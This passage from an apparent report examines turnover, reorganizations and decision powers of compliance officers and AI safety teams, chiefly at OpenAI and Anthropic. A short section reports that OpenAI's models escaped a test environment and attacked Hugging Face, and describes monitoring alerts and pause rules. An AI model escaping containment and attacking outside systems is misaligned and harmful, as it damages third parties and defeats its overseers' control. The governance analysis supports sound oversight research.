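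InvestmentNews' *A decade later, compliance regime gives firms an extraordinary opportunity* (2014) notes that public filings by US investment advisers and mutual funds disclose the compliance chief's name and length of service. A researcher could compare successive filings to work out when each person left. Platforms and AI developers don't have to file anything similar about their heads of safety.

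### Whether a departure causes trouble or signals it

Losing one employee can leave a company unable to do its compliance work. Compliance Week describes enforcement actions against a small Puerto Rican bank and a New York investment adviser that had both failed to plan for the unexpected loss of a key compliance officer. In some firms that officer is the only full-time compliance employee, while in others she has colleagues but none of them knows exactly what she does or how.

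These cases show that losing one person can contribute to a violation, but not how often it does, because a firm that loses its compliance officer and copes doesn't end up in an enforcement action.

Problems at a firm can also cause its compliance chief to leave. Suppose Elena discovers the trader's scheme, the president tells her to ignore it, and she resigns. The regulator uncovers the scheme eight months later. In a table of departures and violations, her resignation would appear to have led to the violation, although the scheme began before she left. A falling budget could produce the same pattern by both driving out the compliance chief and weakening the firm's controls.

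A study could separate these explanations by looking at when the misconduct began, not when it was discovered. It could also compare resignations with departures unrelated to the firm's conduct, such as those due to serious illness. Suppose 2% of advisers commit a violation in an ordinary year, compared with 4% of those that recently lost a compliance chief to illness and 6% of those whose chief resigned. The rise from 2% to 4% would probably be the effect of losing the chief. The further rise to 6% would suggest that some of those who resigned had expected misconduct. The advisers' filings could supply many of the dates, but not the reasons for leaving.

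A board can act before such a study is done. If losing the officer is itself the danger, the company needs a deputy who can take over the work. If the resignation is a warning, the directors need to find out why the officer left, which is much cheaper than employing a deputy. A director could spend an hour with the departing officer, without her managers in the room.

### What prosecutors ask

The US Department of Justice treats turnover among compliance staff as possible evidence about the company. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps prosecutors decide how to resolve a criminal case against a company, how large a penalty to seek and what obligations to impose. The central questions are whether the compliance program is well designed, has enough resources and power to function, and works in practice. In 2026, consultancies such as Forensic Risk Alliance still described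 the September 2024 version as the department's working guidance.

Many of its questions fit the five parts of a mandate.

| Part of a mandate | What prosecutors ask |
|---|---|
| Scope | Do compliance staff also have other duties in the company? |
| Decision rights | Has the company stopped, changed or looked harder at any deal because compliance staff raised concerns? |
| Resources | Has the company refused their requests for resources, and on what grounds? Does it spend far more on technology for finding business than on technology for finding risks? |
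| Reporting line | Do they report directly to anyone on the board or its audit committee? How often do they meet directors, and do senior managers attend? |
| Measure of success | Who reviews the compliance department's performance, and how? |

*Paraphrased from the Department of Justice's guidance.*

The question about decision rights is particularly good because answering it requires examples. If a compliance chief has written power to stop deals but can't name one that anyone stopped or changed in her six years at the company, that power probably has little effect in practice. Ahlawat and colleagues' proposal to count how often managers release updates that failed a bias test also looks at actual decisions.

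The guidance groups its question about the turnover rate with questions about the compliance department's pay, rank and access to decision-makers. An earlier version, from the Department of Justice's Fraud Section, included the turnover question in almost the same words. The guidance sets no threshold for turnover, which is sensible because one resignation in a department of four is 25% turnover and may mean nothing. To interpret the rate, a prosecutor would have to ask why the person left and how long the post stayed empty.

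In October 2026, the head of the Department of Justice's Criminal Division told a conference that boards and top executives must approve ample resources for compliance, according to *ECI-CW TPRM 2026* (Appel, 2026). About five weeks later, the department announced separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" (Department of Justice, 2026). One of the officials responsible for the guidance said that the public is safer when companies limit what their AI agents may do, monitor the effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

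According to a Justice Department memo described in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), companies should be ready to tell prosecutors what they have authorized their AI to do, which tools they use to track risks and how managers learn about incidents. Telling an AI system to "follow the law" is not enough to show that a compliance program works. Prosecutors may give credit to a program with appropriate resources even if it failed to prevent misconduct, especially if it caught the problem early enough for the company to fix and report it.

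A head of AI safety can use this to argue for funding, because a well-funded team that finds problems early could reduce a later penalty. But the memo creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require any particular compliance structure. It also says that unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. Prosecutors ask a company these questions when investigating a possible crime, and a lot of safety work concerns harm that is legal. Ruth's transcription software, for instance, might work badly for people who stammer for years without giving prosecutors a reason to investigate.

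### Internal audit as a training post

Some companies bring people into internal audit for a few years and then move them into management, a practice called rotation. *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2009 report by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main association, which found that most Fortune 500 companies did this systematically. Rotation is useful for studying turnover because these auditors leave as a matter of policy, so their departure is less likely to mean they found something wrong.

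Christ and colleagues first interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs about how rotation might affect a company's accounts, then tested the resulting ideas on archival data. Companies that rotated their internal auditors published less reliable accounts than companies that did not.

There are at least two plausible reasons. One is inexperience. If auditors need six months to learn the job and stay for two years, about a quarter of the department is still learning at any time. If they stay for six years, about 8% is. Another is that an auditor who hopes to join the sales division next year may not want to embarrass its director. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015) stresses that independence and competence matter jointly, and rotation can weaken both.

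Christ and colleagues name three controls that reduced the harm: consistent leadership or supervision of the audit department, oversight by the audit committee, and oversight and direction by management. A permanent head can remember why the department changed a test four years ago, even if everyone who worked on it has left. Directors on the audit committee can question an unusually brief report by an auditor on her future employer.

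These results are better evidence than a survey of people's impressions, but companies choose whether to rotate their internal auditors. A company that sees internal audit mainly as a training ground may also care less about its accounts in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. Christ and colleagues advise companies to consider the drawbacks of rotation before adopting it and to have the right controls in place if they do.

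Rotating the head of internal audit is riskier than rotating the staff, because stable leadership helps offset staff turnover. The head often comes from the finance department, and FM Magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* points out that such a person has worked for the chief financial officer and may do so again. The Institute of Internal Auditors therefore recommends that the audit committee help choose and evaluate the head, and look especially closely at audits of the area the head came from and expects to return to. If possible, the head should also report to someone outside that area.

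Rotation has some advantages. An auditor who has run a factory knows where its managers are likely to hide a problem, and one who later becomes a manager may better understand why controls exist. The Journal of Accountancy lists developing future leaders as a reason for rotating the head of audit, and the magazine CFO quotes a supporter who calls the post a critical stop in a person's development. A department that leads to senior jobs can also attract people who would never accept a "compliance ceiling". Johnson Controls, an industrial company, rotates both the head of audit and more junior staff. CFO reports that an external review by the Institute of Internal Auditors in 2012 found no fault with the arrangement. But the company needed that review to comply with the institute's standards, and a department can meet professional standards and still catch fewer errors than it would with experienced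 staff.

Moving people around inside an organization isn't always harmful. *Refreshing the audit committee* found that moving an existing director onto a company's audit committee was associated with better financial reporting, while bringing in a new director was not. The existing directors presumably already knew the company, and they had less reason than a junior auditor to worry about their next boss. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, rotate inspectors to keep them from becoming too close to the plants they inspect.

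An AI company that lends product engineers to its safety team for 18 months at a time would gain people who know how the models work, and some of them would take an interest in safety back to their old teams. But they would also be testing releases made by people they expect to work with again. The audit research suggests keeping the head of safety in place while the engineers rotate. The company could also stop engineers from testing models made by a team they came from or plan to join, and have the board's risk committee read some of the test reports itself.

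## Safety teams at AI companies: mandates, reorganizations and departures

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether new models could cause a catastrophe, had three heads between late 2023 and July 2026 and spent about ten months of that time without one. All three moved to other work inside OpenAI, so their departures from the team would not appear in the company's turnover figures.

Journalists have covered OpenAI's safety teams far more closely than those of its competitors. That coverage has produced more evidence about OpenAI, and more bad news, but its teams aren't necessarily the least stable in the industry.

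### OpenAI's safety units

Most of the history comes from two news reports. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, from April 2025, covers the earlier teams, and TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, from July 2026, covers the later ones. The "AGI" in one team's name stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

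| Unit | Stated mandate | Leaders | Lifespan | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Work out how to build AI smarter than people safely | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Ended October 2024 | Other departments |
| Mission Alignment | Help staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to February 2026 | Other teams; Achiam became "chief futurist" |
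| Preparedness | Track catastrophic risks from advanced models and protect against them | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Late 2023 onward; whether it still exists is disputed | Separate leads for each type of risk |
| Safety Systems | Align models and evaluate their dangerous abilities | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain (interim from July 2026) | Continuing | Under a vice president of research and safety since July 2026 |

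OpenAI's Superalignment team had an unusually specific budget. When OpenAI announced the team, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. TNW describes the promise as 20% of the company's computing power, which would be a much larger commitment. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, an amount equal to 20% of it in 2023 would be 10% in 2024 and 2.5% in 2026. Obsolete cites reporting that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

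Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved their team's remaining members into its wider research efforts, as Fortune (2024) reported. John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for its competitor Anthropic that August. The AGI Readiness team disbanded in October, when Brundage resigned. Both teams ended in the same month their leaders left, but as with compliance chiefs, the timing doesn't show which caused which. OpenAI may have seen little point in keeping a team without the person it had been built around, or the leaders may have resigned because they expected their teams to be disbanded.

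Accounts differ even on the number of teams dismantled. A second TNW article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), lists three: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness. It omits Mission Alignment, which TNW's July article calls Superalignment's successor. But Mission Alignment's job was to explain the company's mission, while Superalignment researched how to control AI, so it's doubtful that Mission Alignment took over much of Superalignment's work.

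Preparedness lasted longer but lost its leader in July 2024, when OpenAI moved Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to research on AI reasoning without a public announcement. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. If so, his power came more from his personal standing than from his post, and a successor would have had to acquire it again.

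Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily work. In about March 2025, Candela became, in his own words, an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI said at the time that several teams were sharing the preparedness work. By December 2025, it was looking for a single head again. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes an advertisement for someone to lead the strategy and execution of the company's framework for severe risks. OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. By the end of July, he had moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI systems.

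The three heads of preparedness served for about seven, eight and five months. In Jackson's hospital experiment, a greater say in decisions took about six months to have a moderate effect, nearly as long as the average head stayed in the post.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. TNW published an article based on that report. On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, whom the company called its head of safety. TNW added the denial to its article, admitted that it should have asked for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

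The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Different people are now responsible for different types of risk, Scandinaro has another job, and nobody appears to have been laid off. The accounts disagree about whether the remaining staff are still a team. That depends partly on what counts as a team, since a company can remove a team's leader but keep its name, staff and weekly meeting.

It is unclear who now has the powers of the head of preparedness. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, lists the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems among the people who may propose changes to it. Within about three months, the head of safety systems had left the company and the head of preparedness had moved to a different job. Jain became interim head of safety systems, but OpenAI's denial named nobody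 as head of preparedness.

OpenAI had also spread preparedness work across several teams in April 2025, and about eight months later it advertised for a single head. It may do so again, in which case the new head would have to rebuild a group already reorganized at least twice.

The timing made the report more alarming. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On August 7, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its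 largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18.

The slowdown is evidence that breaking up the team didn't take away OpenAI's ability to stop. But OpenAI hasn't said who decided to slow down. A severe incident can also make almost any organization cautious for a while, so one pause just after the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that the new arrangement works.

### Specialists in every team or one team for the whole

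Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued for integration in a July 2026 memo quoted by TNW. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The interviews with AI ethics staff support an earlier role, since their advice was most useful while a product was still being designed.

Suppose an AI company decides in March to let its next model order laboratory supplies. A biosecurity specialist who sits with the developers hears about it that week and can suggest a limit on what the model may order. A central team that receives the finished model in June may see the need for the same limit, but by then the developers have built three other features on top of the ordering ability. TNW adds that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, because the people who write the assessments are far from the people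 who build the models.

One argument for a central team is that risks can combine. For example, a biosecurity specialist might find that the model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus, but judge the risk acceptable because suppliers check their customers' identities. In another department, a cybersecurity specialist might find that the model is good at taking over business accounts, and judge that acceptable because the likely damage is financial. Only someone who read both reports would notice that the model could help a person take over a real laboratory's account and order materials in its name.

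A central team can also apply the same standard to every product, and outsiders know whom to ask afterwards. Critics quoted by TNW also argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product than one that reports separately. Embedding can put every specialist in the position of the hypothetical head of safety, whose boss had a stake in the release date.

Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. She is therefore responsible both for making progress on new models and for scrutinizing them. She can settle disagreements quickly, with information from both sides, but she must now also manage any conflict between the two jobs.

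A company can combine arrangements. Specialists could sit with the developers while a central head of safety hires them, rates their work and reads all their findings. OpenAI describes something close to this, with subject leads who report to Jain. TNW instead describes senior people in the teams that ship the product making the decisions. Both descriptions could be true if the same people have one manager for daily work and another on the organization chart. It would then matter most which manager decides their pay and promotion, and OpenAI hasn't made that public.

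No study has compared the two designs at AI developers. OpenAI could provide some evidence by recording when safety staff first saw each model, how many of their concerns led to changes in it, and how long disagreements took to settle, both before and after July 2026. If an embedded team got access two months earlier but its concerns led to changes in fewer models, the new design would not clearly be an improvement.

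In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which outside specialists work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff work in a secure room on site, where they examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. They may be as close to the work as employees are, but OpenAI managers can't reassign them. OpenAI can presumably still end the pilot.

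### Who can stop a model

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules on who approves a risky model. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), and Anthropic's are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026). The main internal reviewers are OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a single employee.

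| Part of the mandate | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Severe harm from biological, chemical, hacking and self-improvement abilities; the group settles doubtful cases | Catastrophic risks; the officer interprets the policy |
| Decision rights | Recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | Approves training and release decisions, with the chief executive |
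| Resources | Company leadership provides them | The officer oversees whether they are sufficient |
| Appointment and reporting | Leadership appoints members for one year and a chair whose post rotates | Informs the board and an outside trust of decisions; no fixed term |
| Measure of success | None | None for the officer; an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures |

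OpenAI first runs automated tests of a model's dangerous abilities. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has reached a threshold or asks for a deeper investigation. If the model has reached one, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group then recommends a release, more testing or stronger safeguards. Its role is clear but weak, because under OpenAI's framework it can't "filibuster", meaning that leadership may decide without its participation.

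The group does have the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. This power could matter a great deal, because a group that decides which models count can at least make sure that somebody tests them. The day before OpenAI published the framework, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a "frontier" model. Earlier that year it had released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a safety report that called it a frontier model. The invented job advertisement left the same gap by not defining "major launches".

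OpenAI told Obsolete that one-year terms balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Leadership can reappoint members, so the whole group need not change every year. But a member who wants a second term has to keep the approval of the executives whose launches they review. Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for about two months when the framework came out, so her first year would have ended around February 2026. The framework doesn't name the members, which makes it hard for outsiders to track turnover.

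The rules have also become outdated quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level, but it was still promising to revise the framework.

One of the rules it introduced that summer is much more precise. When automated monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams all receive an alert. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, so no one has to win an argument for pausing first. The rule would be clearer still if one named person had to pause the activity, because each team could assume that another will do it.

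OpenAI's board has stronger powers than the advisory group. Fortune (2025) describes its Safety and Security Committee as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticized OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter testified in court that the committee had delayed model releases. Prosecutors ask for this kind of example when they assess a compliance department. But it is hard to know how much difference the delays made without knowing how many there were or how long they lasted.

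The committee has also had turnover. Obsolete names five technical and security leaders who joined the committee when it began in May 2024. Less than a year later, only two still had the same or similar roles at OpenAI. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026 from a US government center that tests AI, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

Anthropic's officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. Under the policy, the officer and the chief executive together judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for a model can go ahead. If the hypothetical test result arrived at Anthropic on a Thursday, the officer could refuse to approve Tuesday's release. The policy doesn't cover what happens if the chief executive disagrees. It most naturally reads as requiring both to agree, which would give each a veto, but an officer might reasonably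 want that confirmed in writing before a disagreement arises.

If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because competitors' models already create much of the risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. The trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, can demand an external review of any risk report.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has several duties that could conflict. The officer proposes changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints that someone has broken it. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting staff complain to another executive, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. In October 2024, the company announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.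 A chief science officer understands the models and has the standing to object to a launch, but also helps build the models that need approval.

The standard the officer applies has changed even more than the officeholder. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy set out required safeguards for each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires risk reports to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. An officer who in 2025 could call for a pause because a required safeguard was missing more often has to weigh risks against benefits in 2026. This gives the officer more discretion but makes a refusal easier to dispute.

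Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026, although several of the changes were small. Revisions can make a mandate clearer without making it stricter. Anthropic (2026) recounts that it once finished some tests three days after a three-month deadline whose exact meaning was unclear. The next version defined the interval more clearly and extended it to six months, which made the rule easier to meet.

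Four other developers published comparable rules in 2025, and these mostly leave decisions to executives or internal councils. Under Google DeepMind's framework, plans for dangerous capabilities go to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Microsoft's framework gives the final decision on a release to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta's mentions review by senior decision-makers. xAI's has "risk owners", each responsible for reducing one type of risk. Naming an owner resolves one of the questions that troubled Ruth, but the owner may still have no power to delay anything.

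### Reasons for leaving

Most people who have publicly explained their departures describe a conflict with their employer's priorities. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Brundage's reasons included a more practical one, that OpenAI's constraints on what he could publish were too tight. He also thought that no AI company was ready for AGI.

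Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organization. He didn't blame a specific decision. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not led its safety work overall.

Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026, after about two years as head of safety systems, when the company put its safety teams under Glaese. TNW quotes Chen's reasons for the reorganization but gives none from Heidecke for leaving, so it is unclear whether the reorganization prompted his departure. Achiam also left that month, about five months after Mission Alignment closed and he became chief futurist. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reported another senior departure, and TNW names the person as Chloé Bakalar.

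David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 is the most informative about mandates. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Yet The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture, not a missing rule. He thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he called for the rigor of a nuclear plant.

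Robinson also objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which he said grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson repeated his criticism a week later in an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

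The Chinese article quotes skeptical online commenters who thought that people who resign from AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they own and have sold. Money could well affect when someone leaves, since a person with valuable shares can afford to quit, but it has no bearing on whether Robinson is right about the launch schedule.

These explanations fit Sawhney and colleagues' finding that role conflict matters more than role ambiguity in whether people intend to leave. Leike and Robinson seem to have known what their jobs were but believed that the company's priorities kept them from doing them properly.

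A former OpenAI employee also described ambiguity, telling Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided up that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. The public would probably never hear about someone who left because their managers described their role differently, since people are more likely to write a public letter about a broken culture than about a confusing job description.

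### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 2, at almost the same time as Robinson's departure became public, the Wall Street Journal reported that three alignment and safety researchers had also left OpenAI. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its policies on sensitive information. It said its investigation confirmed that they had handled such information outside established procedures and damaged the trust its work depends on.

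Achiam, who had left in July, criticized the company for disclosing too little. He accepted that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but argued that the type of information was crucial to judging whether such a damaging step was justified. Most people would judge a researcher who sent model designs to a competitor very differently from one who showed a safety test to an outside expert, though both could have mishandled sensitive information.

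Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Counting all four people as "safety staff who left in October" would mix one resignation with three dismissals. The dismissals could still affect whether colleagues stay, particularly if they can't tell which disclosures are forbidden. In that case, a clear written rule about what researchers may share, and with whom, would help both OpenAI and its staff.

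### Looking for a rate

A list of well-known resignations can't establish whether safety staff leave AI companies unusually often. As with trust and safety teams, companies don't publish the figures needed to calculate a turnover rate, including how many people transfer to other work.

The best-known estimate, now mainly of historical interest, comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. He said in August 2024 that the company's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16, a drop of about 47%. The estimate depends on his judgment of who worked on AGI safety. As with the headcounts at Twitter, the number of people who left could be higher than the net drop of 14. It could also be lower, if some of the 14 moved to other teams or if Kokotajlo stopped counting people whose work had changed.

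Company-wide retention figures provide a rough baseline. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated the share of employees still at each company two years after joining.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

The last column assumes that people are equally likely to leave in either year. If 18% of employees leave in the first year and 18% of the rest leave in the second, about 67% remain.

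At OpenAI's overall attrition rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year. Kokotajlo's estimate of 14 departures is about two and a half times that. If he was roughly right and most of them left the company, AGI safety staff probably did leave faster than their colleagues in that period. But Superalignment collapsed during that period, and one exceptional year doesn't establish a lasting difference. People who resign together also influence each other, so the 14 departures may be closer to two or three independent decisions than to 14.

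After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson described himself as one of the longest-serving people there. Either very high turnover or fast growth could explain this. If a company doubles its staff every year, its workforce is about 11 times as large after three and a half years. Even if nobody left, only about 9% of employees would have been there longer than that.

Other senior people have been leaving OpenAI. Business Insider counted 12 executives who left between January and August 2026, according to TNW's August article. They included a former finance and operating chief who wanted to start something new and a chief revenue officer who stayed for eight months. Another executive stepped back because of illness. If most parts of the company are losing leaders, the loss of a head of safety may have less to do with safety than the headlines suggest, though it would harm the safety team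 just as much.

Many of those who leave stay in the field. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) notes that several former OpenAI employees had moved to Anthropic, and that Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. These moves hurt each company more than they hurt the field, as when platforms hire trust and safety staff from one another.

An AI company could settle much of the uncertainty about turnover on its safety teams by publishing a short table each year. The table would give the number of safety staff in January and how many people resigned, lost their jobs, moved to other work or joined during the year, with the same figures for the rest of the company. It would also need to show how long each head of a safety team had been in the post. Without those tenures, OpenAI could report that it had retained all three of its heads of preparedness,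 since all three were still at the company when the next reorganization began.

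## How departures become lost knowledge and weaker results

How much departures weakened OpenAI's safety teams depends on what the people who left knew and whether anyone who stayed knows it too, so even a complete list of departures wouldn't be enough to measure the damage. Researchers have measured such losses mainly in shipyards, ambulance companies and shops, where results are easy to count. Turnover usually does some harm in these workplaces, though often less than a manager who has just lost a good employee would expect.

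### What people, records and routines lose

Suppose the invented company's Thursday test asks a model 1,000 questions about dangerous chemicals and raises an alarm at 30 harmful answers. The engineer who designed it chose 30 because the scoring software sometimes flags answers about chemistry homework as dangerous, which caused both earlier false alarms. Only she knew this reason, so the company loses it when she leaves. It also loses skills that are hard to write down, such as recognizing when a harmless-looking answer deserves a second look.

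The records are all still there after she leaves, but only she knew which of three folders held the current version, and she was the one who corrected the instructions whenever something changed. Six months later, a colleague installs better scoring software that no longer makes the homework mistake. Nobody thinks to lower the threshold, so the test now misses models it should catch.

A routine can outlast everyone who designed it, as long as enough people keep performing it, but its purpose can be forgotten. For example, a team might have two people run every test together so that the second can look for homework answers mixed in with the harmful ones. After she leaves, her replacement might not know this and might check only that the program has finished. A later newcomer may then drop the second person, since having one seems to achieve nothing.

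Hiring can also dilute a group's knowledge. *Turnover-induced Forgetting* (López and Suñé) describes a firm whose productivity fell even as its cumulative output grew, because it was hiring workers with less experience than average. A safety team that grows from ten people to twenty may have lost nobody, but its typical member now has far less experience, and its veterans spend part of each week answering questions.

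### Knowing whom to ask

Much of what a team can do depends on its members knowing who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory and developed the idea in the 1980s from studying couples. If one partner remembers when the car needs a service and the other remembers relatives' birthdays, each can use the other's memory, as long as both know who remembers what. On the safety team, everybody took chemistry questions to the engineer, so nobody else needed to learn much chemistry.

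For the first few months after an engineer leaves, people in other departments won't think to ask her successor, even if he is the better chemist, and he won't know that one particular lawyer can get a release date moved. He can read her files in a week, but learning whom to ask about what will take him much longer.

In a 1995 experiment, Liang, Moreland and Argote taught people to assemble a radio, either individually or in groups of three, and about a week later had everyone build one in groups of three. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. In a follow-up, Moreland and colleagues trained people in groups and then reshuffled them before the test. The advantage largely disappeared, although everyone had learned the task in a group and nobody had left the experiment. The reshuffling is about as close to a reorganization as a laboratory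 experiment can get, though building a radio is much simpler than judging whether a model is dangerous.

### Counting people and pairs

If 30% of a team leaves each year and everyone is equally likely to go, 70% of the original members remain after one year, 49% after two and about 34% after three. The same turnover rate can do much less damage when departures are concentrated in a few posts. If the same three posts out of ten change hands every year and the other seven people stay, 70% of the original team remains after three years.

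When some members leave a team, it loses a larger share of its working relationships than of its people. A team of *n* people contains *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 pairs, so a team of ten has 45. If three people leave at once, the remaining seven form 21 pairs, which means the team has lost 30% of its members and 53% of its pairs.

| What happens to a team of ten | People who leave the company | Original pairs still on the same team |
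|---|---|---|
| Three people resign | 3 | 21 |
| The company splits the team into two groups of five | 0 | 20 |
| The company sends each member to a different team | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the team in half breaks up slightly more working pairs than three resignations do, and moving each member to a different team breaks up all of them. Neither change involves turnover, so the AI ethics staff who described frequent reorganizations may have lost many of their working relationships even if no colleague left for another employer.

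Counting pairs exaggerates the harm in some ways. People can still message their old teammates after a reorganization, although someone who has joined a competitor usually can't discuss a former employer's models. Some pairs also rarely work together. But the count leaves out relationships with people elsewhere in the company, the ones Ruth needed most.

The effect of turnover also depends on who leaves and when. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* proposes looking at how capable the leavers, remaining members and newcomers are, how the departures are distributed across positions, and whether they cluster in time. If the only three people who test for biological risks resign at once, the team can't do that work. If they leave four months apart, each successor has a chance to learn from those who remain before the next departure.

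### A stock of experience that shrinks

Economists and management researchers often treat a company's knowledge as a stock. The company adds to it by doing the work and loses part of it over time:

K<sub>t</sub> = λK<sub>t−1</sub> + q<sub>t</sub>

Here K<sub>t</sub> is the stock of useful experience at the end of the current period, and K<sub>t−1</sub> is the stock at the end of the previous one. The term q<sub>t</sub> is the new experience gained during the current period, which researchers usually measure by counting output, such as ships built or ambulance runs. The retention rate λ is the share of the old stock that is still useful, so λ is 1 when the company loses none of it.

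Suppose two new safety teams each run ten tests a quarter. One retains 90% of its experience each quarter, and the other 70%. Their stocks of experience, measured in tests, grow as follows.

| Point in time | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| End of quarter 1 | 10 | 10 |
| End of quarter 2 | 19 | 17 |
| End of quarter 4 | 34 | 25 |
| End of quarter 8 | 57 | 31 |
| Long-run level | 100 | 33 |
| One year after quarter 8, if testing stops | 37 | 8 |

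Both teams have run 80 tests after two years, so an annual report could accurately list the same total for each. But the second team has nearly stopped improving, because each quarter it gains ten tests' worth of experience and loses about nine. In the long run, a team's stock of experience approaches q / (1 − λ), where q is the number of tests it runs each quarter and λ is the share of experience it retains from one quarter to the next. A modest difference in retention therefore makes the first team's long-run stock three times as large as the second's.

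The model doesn't show why experience loses its value. People may leave, those who stay may get out of practice, or a new kind of AI model may make old tests irrelevant. A company would need a different remedy for each.

### Forgetting in shipyards, aircraft plants and ambulances

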